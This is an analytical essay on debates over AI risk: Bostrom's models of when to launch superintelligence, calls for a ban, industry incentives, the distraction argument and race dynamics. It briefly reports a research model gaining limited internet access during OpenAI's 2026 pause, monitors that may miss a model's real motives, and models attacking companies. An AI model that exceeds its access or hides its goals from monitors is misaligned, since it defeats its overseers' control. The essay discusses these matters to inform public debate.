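None of the executives publicly defended rule by AI, so their stated positions are closer than the headlines suggest. The harder question is where a task becomes government. Driving a car is plainly a task, but deciding who gets a kidney transplant, who gets parole or how much each citizen receives from the profits of automation is much closer to governing. In a 2024 essay, Amodei described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people, perhaps on the basis of human values. The Straits Times pointed out in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) that his reply did not address his earlier remarks.

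The dispute is partly about what makes a future good. Suppose an AI system could divide a country's health budget so well that 1,000 more people survived each year than under elected officials. If only results matter, keeping the officials in charge means 1,000 more deaths a year. If governing themselves is part of what makes people's lives good, the citizens would lose something valuable by handing over the decision, and they would have to decide whether keeping it was worth that many lives. Amodei has said that there will be many cases in which people should stay in charge even if they decide less well, so he also gives self-government some weight of its own.

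Others defend human control only as a precaution, because nobody can yet check whether an AI system's judgement deserves trust. Better evidence about AI would weaken that argument, but it wouldn't persuade someone who values self-government for its own sake. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's terms, self-government might be one of the factors that multiply together to determine how good the future is, in which case handing control to AI could ruin a future that was excellent in every other way. If self-government is only a means to good decisions, a wiser decision-maker might be humanity's best chance of reaching the narrow target of an excellent future.

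Moorhouse describes a similar division among people who think about the long-term future. Some hold what he calls a "humanity forever" view, that a great future carries on recognisably human values. Others think a great future must differ radically from the present, perhaps with other kinds of beings in charge. Both groups want to prevent an AI catastrophe, but they could disagree profoundly about what should come next. Until they settle that, both have a reason to prefer handovers that people can reverse, since a permanent one would decide the question for everyone. But people can only take decisions back in practice if they still know how to make them.

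The disagreement is most practical when it comes to autonomous weapons. In a February interview with CBS, Amodei argued that democracies may eventually need fully autonomous weapons to defend themselves if their adversaries deploy them first. The Pope wants governments to move towards prohibiting such weapons. An enforceable ban would satisfy both, because then no adversary would have the weapons. Without one, a democracy might have to either let machines decide whom to kill or risk defeat by a dictatorship that already lets them.

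## Whether safety is worth a delay

Premise 4 of the safety argument is that safety work can lower the danger without sacrificing too much. Much of this work costs only money, because researchers can test and monitor AI systems while their colleagues build new ones. Far more is lost if developers have to stop and wait for safety research to catch up. About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from disease and old age. If superintelligence could cure both, delaying it by a year would deprive around 60 million people of the chance of a much longer life.

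### Bostrom's two answers

Nick Bostrom's 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste" starts from an even larger estimate of the loss from delay. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has roughly 10^13 stars. If each could support ten billion people, more than ten trillion potential lives would be lost with every second of delay in settling them.

Bostrom concluded that safety matters much more than speed, although his argument may sound like a case for hurrying. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay would waste only a tiny share of the time available, whereas extinction would waste all of it. If settlers would otherwise have a billion years, starting ten million years late loses 1% of that time. An extra percentage point of extinction risk causes the same expected loss. Bostrom therefore estimated that lowering existential risk by one percentage point was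 worth a delay of more than ten million years.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only people now alive and gives nearly the opposite advice. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He recommends being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", so developers should reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before releasing it widely.

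The two papers are consistent. Bostrom had already pointed out in 2003 that someone who cares only about existing people must weigh the risk of extinction against the risk that those people die of old age first, and so has a reason to want faster progress. The later paper works out how much faster it should be on that view.

### The threshold for launching now

Bostrom's simplest model offers two options, launching superintelligence immediately or never. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, medicine might keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old today, about 0.07%, which would give a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. Let *x* be the probability that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching raises life expectancy if

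(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97%.

The general version also allows for changes in the quality of life. Launching is better if

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) / (*q*₁ × *m*₀)

The yearly risk of death is *m*₀ without superintelligence and *m*₁ after a successful launch. The value of a year of life is *q*₀ before the launch and *q*₁ after it. A constant yearly risk *m* gives a life expectancy of 1/*m*, so life expectancies of 40 and 1,400 years mean that *m*₀ is 1/40 and *m*₁ is 1/1,400. Life without superintelligence is then worth *q*₀/*m*₀, and life after a successful launch is worth *q*₁/*m*₁. The formula comes from comparing *q*₀/*m*₀ with (1 − *x*)*q*₁/*m*₁.

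If life after the launch is twice as good, the threshold rises to 98.6%. If superintelligence adds only 20 years and life gets no better, the threshold falls to 33%.

### How long to wait

Developers can also launch later, after safety research has lowered the risk. Bostrom assumes that the risk falls by a fixed percentage each year and calculates the delay that gives people alive today the most expected years of life.

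| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay |
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The column for a 50% risk shows why both very slow and very fast progress favour an early launch. If the risk falls by 1% a year, the first year of waiting lowers it from 50% to 49.5%, a gain of half a percentage point. But in the model about 2.5% of people die during that year, and each of them loses a 50% chance of a very long life. That is an average loss of about 1.25 points, so waiting isn't worthwhile. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the first year gains five points, and waiting is worthwhile until the yearly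 gain shrinks to match the loss from deaths. If the risk falls by 90% a year, it reaches 5% after one year and 0.5% after two, so waiting longer would reduce it very little.

The best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

where *r* is the continuous rate of safety progress, equal to −ln(1 − *g*) for a yearly fall of *g*. With a 10% yearly fall this comes to 19%. People following the model would therefore stop waiting while there was still nearly a one in five chance of killing everyone.

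The model overestimates the harm from short delays. Its death rate of 2.5% a year would mean about 200 million deaths annually, more than three times the real number, because it spreads deaths evenly over time, while most people now alive are decades from dying. If the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, waiting one year lowers it by two points, to 18%. In the model, deaths during that year offset about two points, so the delay roughly breaks even. At the real death rate, they would offset only about 0.6 points.

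Discounting the future also lengthens the best delay, because it makes the centuries that superintelligence might add worth much less today. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the best delay for a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year rises from zero to 29 years.

The best launch date also varies from person to person. Suppose the risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year. By Bostrom's equation, someone with five years left to live should want the launch today, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait almost 13 years. By then, the first person will very probably have died. Bostrom argues that a society that gives extra weight to the worst off, including the old and the sick, has a reason to launch sooner.

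### Why Bostrom would pause late

The advice to hurry and then pause comes from a more detailed model, in which safety research speeds up once AGI exists because researchers can study the real system and use it in their work. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months, 25% for the next year, 5% for the five years after that, and 2% from then on. If AGI already existed, the best pause would be 3.6 months at an initial risk of 5%, 1.3 years at 20%, and 6.3 years at 80%.

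Suppose instead that AGI is five years away, the starting risk is 20%, and safety research will lower that risk by only 5% a year until AGI arrives. People now alive would do best if developers could somehow build AGI immediately and then wait 1.3 years before launching it. This result depends on the guess that a year of research with AGI is worth much more than a year without it. If researchers can learn nearly as much from today's models, there is less reason to hurry.

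Bostrom also considers tests that reveal how dangerous a system is. A developer could then launch early if the system kept passing and wait if it kept failing. In one scenario the tests lengthened the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years, and in another they shortened it from 6.3 to 4.2. The tests only help if the people in charge are willing to change their plans after a bad result.

### What the surgery comparison leaves out

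When surgery kills a patient, everyone else lives on. Suppose eight billion people each had a separate operation with a 20% risk of death. About 1.6 billion would die, and the rest could mourn them, raise their children and carry on their work. A single AI launch with a 20% risk of killing everyone has the same expected number of deaths, but if it went wrong, nobody would be left to do those things. Bostrom's model treats the two as equal because it counts only the years that existing people can expect to live.

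In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reader argued that, by the same arithmetic, a 97% chance that everyone dies is no worse than killing 97% of people so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would agree to the killing. Bostrom replied that his threshold shows when life expectancy goes up, not which risks are acceptable, and that killing people may be wrong in a way that letting technology advance is not. That reply is fair, although his table of thresholds is headed "Acceptable AI-risk".

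Whether future people count matters even more. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) compares the risk of launching superintelligence with the risk that something else destroys humanity first. For example, Toby Ord's estimates imply an existential risk of about 0.07% a year from everything except AI. If safe superintelligence would end those other dangers, and the risk from AI starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, humanity's chance of surviving is highest after a wait of about 32 years, when the risk from AI is down to 0.7%. If only the life expectancy of existing people counts, the same figures give a delay of eight months and a risk of 19%. With the longer wait, roughly two billion people now alive would die before the launch.

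Even a modest concern for later generations makes the delay much longer. Another reader of Bostrom's paper reran his model assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for everyone who might come after them. In the case just described, the delay grew from eight months to 11 years. Those people could still expect to live about 1,000 years.

But caring about future people doesn't always favour waiting. *How do AI timelines affect existential risk* points out that a delay also prolongs humanity's exposure to other dangers, such as engineered pathogens, which superintelligence might have prevented. Delay therefore tends to reduce the total risk only if AI accounts for a large part of it. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also found that developers who care only about their own survival should accept more risk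 than that, so better safety techniques could backfire. A selfish developer who refuses to launch at a risk of 30% might go ahead once a new technique lowers it to 15%, even if a few more years of work would lower it to 2%.

The promised gain in lifespan is the least certain part of the model. Bostrom says he picked 1,400 years somewhat arbitrarily to illustrate his point, and that lives could be far longer. But if only one person in ten could get the treatment and everyone else still had 40 years, the average would be 176 years and the threshold would fall from 97% to 77%. The model also has no outcome worse than death, such as permanent servitude under whoever controls the AI. Bostrom notes, however, that a takeover by misaligned AI might not kill everyone.

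Ordinary medicine might slow ageing too, perhaps with help from AI well short of superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that people would then lose much less by waiting. If they became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, he thinks it might make sense to launch in 50 years, because most of them would still be alive. He doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, which is a serious gap in a paper about how long to wait.

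### Häggström's criticism

The mathematician Olle Häggström objects both to Bostrom's argument and to his decision to publish it. He complains in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom considers almost nothing except how long and how well existing people live, although many of them, including Häggström, also care about future generations. He doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000.

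He also thinks that nobody should take such a gamble on other people's behalf without asking them. He admits that requiring everyone's agreement would go too far, because it would amount to a complete prohibition, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent. This omission weakens the comparison with surgery, since a surgeon needs the patient's permission however good the odds are.

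Häggström calls Bostrom's statement that he is adopting only one perspective "a kind of deniability clause". He expected Bostrom to answer critics by saying that the recommendations were not his own. Bostrom came close to saying this in the discussion of the paper, where he wrote that he would not argue that a view which counts only existing people is correct, or that he would "all-things-considered endorse" it. He thinks it could be part of a better view, and that when ethics is complicated it helps to study one part at a time.

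This is a good defence of doing the calculation, and the paper says plainly that it does not by itself support any policy. But its wording is less careful when it calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" for developing superintelligence, because the analogy works only if nobody except existing people matters much. A government that took the slogan as advice would be relying on a moral view that Bostrom doesn't hold.

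### The case for a ban

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a worldwide ban with no end date. They think that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence's goals with people's, and that one failure anywhere would kill everyone, so a pause by one company or country would protect no one. Their ban would cover advanced AI development, its computing infrastructure, and research into better algorithms, which could let people build a dangerous system with fewer chips. They are open to building superintelligence eventually, and would like genetically enhanced people of extraordinary intelligence to work out how to do it safely, presumably after a very long delay. The October 2025 statement asks for less, since its prohibition is conditional.

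Someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky and Soares can support a long halt without caring about future generations. Even in Bostrom's model, it is best never to launch if the risk is 99% and safety research makes no progress. If the risk instead falls by 10% a year, the best delay is about 16 years. Bostrom differs from Yudkowsky and Soares partly because he takes lower risks and faster progress seriously.

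He also has practical objections. A pause that comes too early might look pointless, and people might then refuse to pause when it would help. A national ban could push the work into secret programmes, into military ones if it exempts national security, or into less cooperative countries. A ban that stopped the training of new models but not improvements in chips could make resuming training more dangerous. If the computing power available for the largest training run doubled every year during a five-year halt, the first run afterwards could be 32 times as large as the last one before it, and nobody would have experience with the systems in between.

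Yudkowsky and Soares's ban avoids this last problem because it also covers chips and research. But it would need much stronger enforcement, and Bostrom fears that a world authority able to stop AI research everywhere could drift towards tyranny or keep the ban for ever. One reader answered that most of his examples describe pauses that fail, and that governments already control nuclear materials without a world dictatorship. Large data centres are hard to hide and inspectors can count chips, but research would be harder to police because a better algorithm can be a few pages of mathematics.

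### Pauses in practice

OpenAI paused twice in 2026. The first time, it stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* says the company used the time to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it tested smaller ones. Under a new rule announced in August, monitoring tools should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and staff must pause the run if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

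The second pause lasted from September 20 to October 1. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet, as it reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

These pauses are good evidence that a leading company can stop its most important work and restart it with better safeguards. But they were short, and much of the work was on containment and monitoring, which engineers know how to improve. Finding out whether a model has dangerous goals could take much longer. As Fortune notes, a model's written reasoning doesn't always reveal its real motives, so even good monitoring may miss dangerous goals. In Bostrom's detailed scenario, a risk of only 5% would justify a pause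 of 3.6 months, several times as long as either of OpenAI's.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause on its own in some circumstances, a decision its critics cited in November, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). Anthropic has still argued that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" the development of the most advanced AI, as quoted in The Executive Brief's *Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki map OpenAI’s “third phase” and IPO-day priorities*.

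A company can consistently and sincerely want a joint pause while refusing to pause alone, though this stance is convenient for a company that wants to keep going. Suppose two equally advanced companies could each launch superintelligence today with a 20% risk of catastrophe, or in a year with a 10% risk. If both wait, the risk halves. If only one waits, the other launches at 20%, and the company that waited gives up its competitive position without making anyone safer.

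A company with a clear lead can avoid this problem by using some of that lead to pause and work on safety. Bostrom likes this kind of pause best because it needs no new authority and ends by itself when a rival catches up. But he thinks any lead is now only a few months, which is shorter than many of the delays in his tables. For a longer pause, he suggests that the United States and China could agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that their biggest AI data centres were idle.

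## Whether the framing serves its speakers or distracts from present harms

Some critics object less to the forecasts than to the effects of constantly calling AI humanity's most important and most dangerous technology. They argue that such talk enriches the people who engage in it, distracts from harms AI already causes, and speeds up the race those people warn about. These criticisms could be right even if AI proves as important and dangerous as anyone has predicted.

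### Who gains from grand claims

The argument from self-interest is that people who make grand claims about AI gain so much money, staff and political influence from them that they would make the claims whether or not they were true, so nobody should take their word for it. Messer (2026) wrote in *The death of humanity* that most people who call AI dangerous need it to be dangerous, because that makes them important. The investor Marc Andreessen, whom Fisher and Severini quote, suspected some chief executives of wanting regulation that would protect them from new competitors.

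The first premise is true of some speakers. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in its initial public offering on November 19, 2026, the largest ever, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The warning is weak evidence of a sales pitch, since American law requires companies to tell investors about serious risks.

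Anthropic's lobbying is more revealing. It opposed SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, but endorsed SB 53, which *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) calls far weaker. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replies that the company argued for a stronger SB 53 than the one that passed. In October 2026 the press obtained a federal bill, drafted by Anthropic, that would have overridden significant parts of state AI law. According to *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal lobbying, explained that policymakers had asked to see its proposals as a bill. This record doesn't fit Andreessen's theory very well, because a company that wanted to keep out newcomers would favour the strictest rules. It better fits a company that wants, also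 out of self-interest, moderate rules that are the same in every state.

Executives gain more from the claim that AI is important than from the claim that it is dangerous. Investors will pay a great deal for a share in the most important technology in history, but danger can lead to regulation and delay. On September 14, two days after Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development, stocks slipped in morning trading on the prospect of a slowdown. Safety charities have the opposite interest, because donors are more likely to support them if AI seems dangerous. People who deny the danger have interests too. Messer is a technology entrepreneur, and Jensen Huang, who calls the risks overblown, runs the company that sells most AI chips.

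Many people who warn about AI have less to gain. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) points out that the signers of the 2023 extinction statement included academics and members of civil society who don't share the executives' interests. Geoffrey Hinton said he left Google in 2023 so he could talk about AI's dangers without considering how this affected the company. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation from Anthropic about ten weeks before the share sale. Fortune (2026) reported his complaint that the two companies cared more about beating their competitors than about safety. The AI researchers whose median estimate of the risk of catastrophe was 5% had nothing obvious to gain from giving estimates above 0%.

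Someone who gives up a good job may still enjoy attention or want to please their friends. Giving up the job is strong evidence that they are sincere, but sincere people are often wrong.

### How much to discount an interested witness

A motive to make a claim doesn't show that the claim is false. Companies that sell smoke alarms have good reason to talk about house fires, which are a real danger. But a motive does make a person's word less informative, because they might have said the same thing even if it were false.

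Suppose a listener thinks there is a 5% chance that AI is extremely dangerous. If an executive who profits from warnings would give one 90% of the time if the danger were real and 60% of the time if it were not, hearing the warning should raise the listener's estimate only to about 7%. If a researcher with nothing to gain would give one 40% of the time in the first case and 4% in the second, hearing it should raise the estimate to about 34%. If the executive would give a warning in every case, the estimate should stay at 5%. At worst, self-interest makes a warning worthless as evidence, and the listener has to rely on other evidence.

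The discount applies only to claims people have to take on trust. Nobody needs to trust Anthropic to accept the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because a computer can check it. Risto Uuk, one of the philosophers who examined the arguments against existential risk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on that risk. His employer is a reason to be wary of his opinions, but readers can judge his arguments for themselves.

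Messer makes a similar mistake in reverse. He cites a March 2026 paper in which Anthropic's economists found no detectable rise in unemployment among the workers most exposed to AI. This is useful evidence about jobs, and it is more credible because it comes from a company whose leaders have warned of disruption. But its publication also counts against his theory that such companies need people to be afraid, since Anthropic could have withheld it.

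### The case that catastrophe distracts from present harms

Attention, money and political effort are limited, and people who make the distraction argument say that talk of extinction uses up a large share of all three, leaving less for addressing biased decisions, misinformation and the loss of privacy. A 2023 editorial in Nature, discussed in *Big bang, low bar*, called for people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, says that Anthropic has concentrated on distant catastrophes since its first safety policy and neglected harms from current AI, such as ordinary chatbot errors.

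The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres gave a more radical version in their 2024 paper *The TESCREAL Bundle*, written to explain why so many companies are trying to build AGI. The acronym stands for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists, for example, want to use technology to give people much longer lives and new abilities. Gebru and Torres trace the values behind the pursuit of AGI to the twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics movement. They argue that the eugenicists' racism, ableism and other prejudices remain widespread among people building AGI, who produce systems that harm marginalised groups and concentrate power. They say these people use the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to avoid accountability.

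The historical part of this argument is a reason to check whether old prejudices have survived, but only evidence about today's developers and their systems can show that they have. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, who developed the statistics of correlation, were leading eugenicists, but that doesn't make correlation coefficients less useful. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, asks whether the label is informative. It covers people who want to build superintelligence as fast as possible and people who want to ban it, so it is a poor guide to what someone thinks governments should do.

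Gebru and Torres's engineering argument doesn't depend on this history. As Jaiswal (2025) explains in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they think nobody can make a system safe if its uses are undefined. Engineers can test a bridge because they know roughly what traffic it will carry, but nobody can list everything that people will ask an AGI to do. Gebru and Torres therefore want researchers to build systems for defined tasks, with safety protocols for each. The incidents of 2026 give them some support, since models attacked real companies in conditions that their testers hadn't planned for. One reply is that ordinary computers also have no defined purpose, and people have made them reasonably safe by regulating particular uses, such as medical devices. But this is harder with a system that chooses its own steps. The argument gives another reason not to build AGI, rather than showing that fears about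 it are a distraction.

Swoboda and colleagues set out the distraction argument step by step and found gaps in it. One premise is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023, but they found no evidence that talk of extinction caused the growth. They think ChatGPT more likely caused both the investment and the worry. Even if the talk attracted money, some of it could pay for work on present harms.

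### What the survey experiments found

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction claim in three online experiments between February and June 2024. The experiments included 10,800 people, each of whom took part only once. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

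Hoes and Gilardi randomly divided participants into groups. One group read five headlines and opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another read about its immediate harms, and a third read about its benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that style wouldn't affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

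The headlines about existential risk made people more worried about it. Ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how much they changed.

| Rating of immediate harms | First or second experiment | Third experiment |
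|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1–10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Size of impact (1–10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Five of the six changes are increases, and the sixth is a fall of 0.42 in how large people thought the impact would be. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests, three or four would normally look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the fall missed the usual 5% threshold, at 5.1%. Of the six changes, only the rise of 0.18 clearly passed it.

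The fall did not appear again in the third experiment, so it deserves less weight. The figures from that experiment imply a 95% confidence interval of about −0.2 to +0.4, which makes a drop as large as 0.42 unlikely. Averaging the two results gives a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale, too small to matter much. Participants in the third experiment also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

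This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people stop caring about bias or job losses, at least in the short run. But it can't show the effect of years of such coverage, and it is weak evidence about budgets and laws. Participants rated each danger separately, so they could worry more about one without worrying less about another, whereas a parliamentary committee has to divide limited time among them. If it can hold ten hearings on AI a year and gives four to AI takeover, only six remain for everything else, even if its members care about discrimination as much as before.

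Warnings about extinction can change what institutions discuss. Less than two weeks after the 2023 statement, UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed steps towards the global governance of AI and presented them as a response to the statement. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Hoes and Gilardi's results leave open how such warnings affect funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Researchers could investigate this by comparing the grants, staff and hearings that existential risk and present harms each received before and after 2023. They would also need to count measures that help with both, such as rules requiring companies to report incidents. Existential risk has hardly crowded out other concerns, at least among AI researchers, since very few of those in the University College London survey named it as their main worry.

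### How belief in AI's importance feeds the race

The third criticism is that people who believe AI will decide the future have a strong reason to build it before anyone else. If a company also believes it is more careful than its rivals, it can treat winning as a safety measure. Its rivals then have to hurry, which leaves everyone less time for safety.

Anthropic is an example of concern about safety leading to another frontier AI company. Seven former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders weren't taking safety seriously enough, and it is now among the leading companies in the field.

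On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signers say Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, yet is racing "to build it first". They also accuse it of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while weakening its safety pledges, and conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". According to Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, the Center added in its announcement that Anthropic was presenting self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage.

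The signers hold very different views about AI. They include Torres, Nate Soares, who wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI faster. Some have a stake in the matter, such as Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded Anthropic's competitor xAI, and Thomas Wolf, who co-founded Hugging Face, which distributes models that compete with Anthropic's. Others, such as the mathematician Peter Scholze, have no obvious stake. The statement objects that only Anthropic calls itself a safety company while racing. Its preamble says that Anthropic's rivals are racing too, and the statement doesn't show that Anthropic is more dangerous than they are.

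Anthropic defends its approach as a "calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming regardless, the company would rather have safety-focused developers at the frontier than leave it to others. Amodei calls his strategy a "race to the top", in which Anthropic raises standards across the industry by showing that a company can be careful and still succeed. In an October 2026 reply to the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he argued that this strategy works far better from the frontier.

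Amodei listed choices that had cost Anthropic money, including its strong safeguards against biological weapons. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic also held back its Mythos model for four months and turned away companies under Chinese control. Calvin's counterexamples included $500 billion of deals for computing power, heavy spending on speeding up AI research, and dropping commitments to pause unilaterally. Amodei called the spending ordinary business and defended the dropped commitments as necessary flexibility, but accepted that some of Calvin's other examples were mistakes. Mowshowitz agrees that Amodei's choices were costly, though he thinks other considerations forced several of them.

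Choices that require sacrifice are better evidence of sincerity than speeches are, but the bet can fail even if everyone at Anthropic is sincere. Suppose that safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe by 10% a year, and that competition from one more leading company makes superintelligence arrive a year sooner. To make up for the lost year, that company must improve safety across the industry enough to cut the risk by 10%, or by 19% if superintelligence arrives two years sooner. Amodei's list shows that Anthropic took precautions, but the bet also requires rivals to take precautions they would otherwise have skipped. Nobody has measured how much Anthropic speeds up AI development, or how much it improves safety at other companies, well enough to say whether the bet is succeeding.

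Believing that powerful AI is coming regardless also helps bring it about, as Fisher and Severini argue about the belief that AGI is inevitable. Calvin quoted an Anthropic comment, "you can't do safety from second place", which would justify every company in trying to come first. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed.

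This criticism applies more to the claim that AI is important than to the claim that it must be safe. Someone who thinks AI will decide the future and sees no danger in it has a strong reason to race. Fear of AI can slow people down. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman both called for a slower pace, although their companies are still competing. Profit and national rivalry would drive much of the race even if nobody had mentioned extinction.

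### Two rejections from opposite sides

Audrey Watters thinks that even people who call AI a normal technology concede too much. In a talk on November 23, 2026, she agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor that people who predict doom exaggerate what AI can do and ignore society's ability to respond. But she argued that calling AI "normal" preserves the old story in which technology always moves towards progress and everyone has to adapt. She believes people have a choice about the future, although predictions of both doom and abundance tell them they don't.

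She draws on the historian David Noble, who studied how corporate and military interests shaped factory automation in the United States after the Second World War. In one of his cases, manufacturers could have used machine tools that recorded and repeated a skilled machinist's movements. They mostly chose tools that ran on instructions written by engineers, which Noble attributed partly to managers' desire for control over the shop floor. If he was right, manufacturers did not choose these tools simply because they were the best available. Similarly, a school might ask how its teachers should adapt to chatbots without asking whether the pupils need them.

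This is a useful correction to any forecast that treats the use of AI as something that simply happens. Watters is less convincing when she denies that AI works as advertised. Many products do fail, but AI systems have now solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for more than a century. Refusal also has limits, because a school that rejects chatbots protects its own pupils but can't stop a company elsewhere from building a dangerous system. That would take laws and treaties, which many of those she calls "doomers" are asking for.

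President Trump rejected the warnings for almost the opposite reason. On September 14, 2026, he called the idea that AI would take over the world or destroy humanity a "HOAX", and described efforts to limit AI as a "SICK conspiracy" that pleased only China, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. His adviser David Sacks had already blamed the alarm on a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex", according to Basu's *I am the Hoax Buster* (2026). Trump rejects the claim about AI's safety but accepts the one about its importance, since he wants the United States to build it quickly and stay ahead of China.

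A hoax requires people to spread a story they know to be false. Coxon's resignation and thousands of researchers' survey answers are hard to explain that way, and OpenAI interrupted its most important work twice in 2026 because of safety problems. These people could all be mistaken, but Trump offered no evidence that they were lying.

He was right to ask when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. If the regulation would ruin their companies, asking for it is unusually strong evidence that they believe their own warnings. If it would mainly hurt their competitors, as Andreessen suspects, it wouldn't bankrupt their own companies. Trump also took credit for stopping Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI needs no control beyond a good president. A future president might be less willing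 or able to step in, and a company would still need some way to notice a dangerous system before anyone could tell the president.
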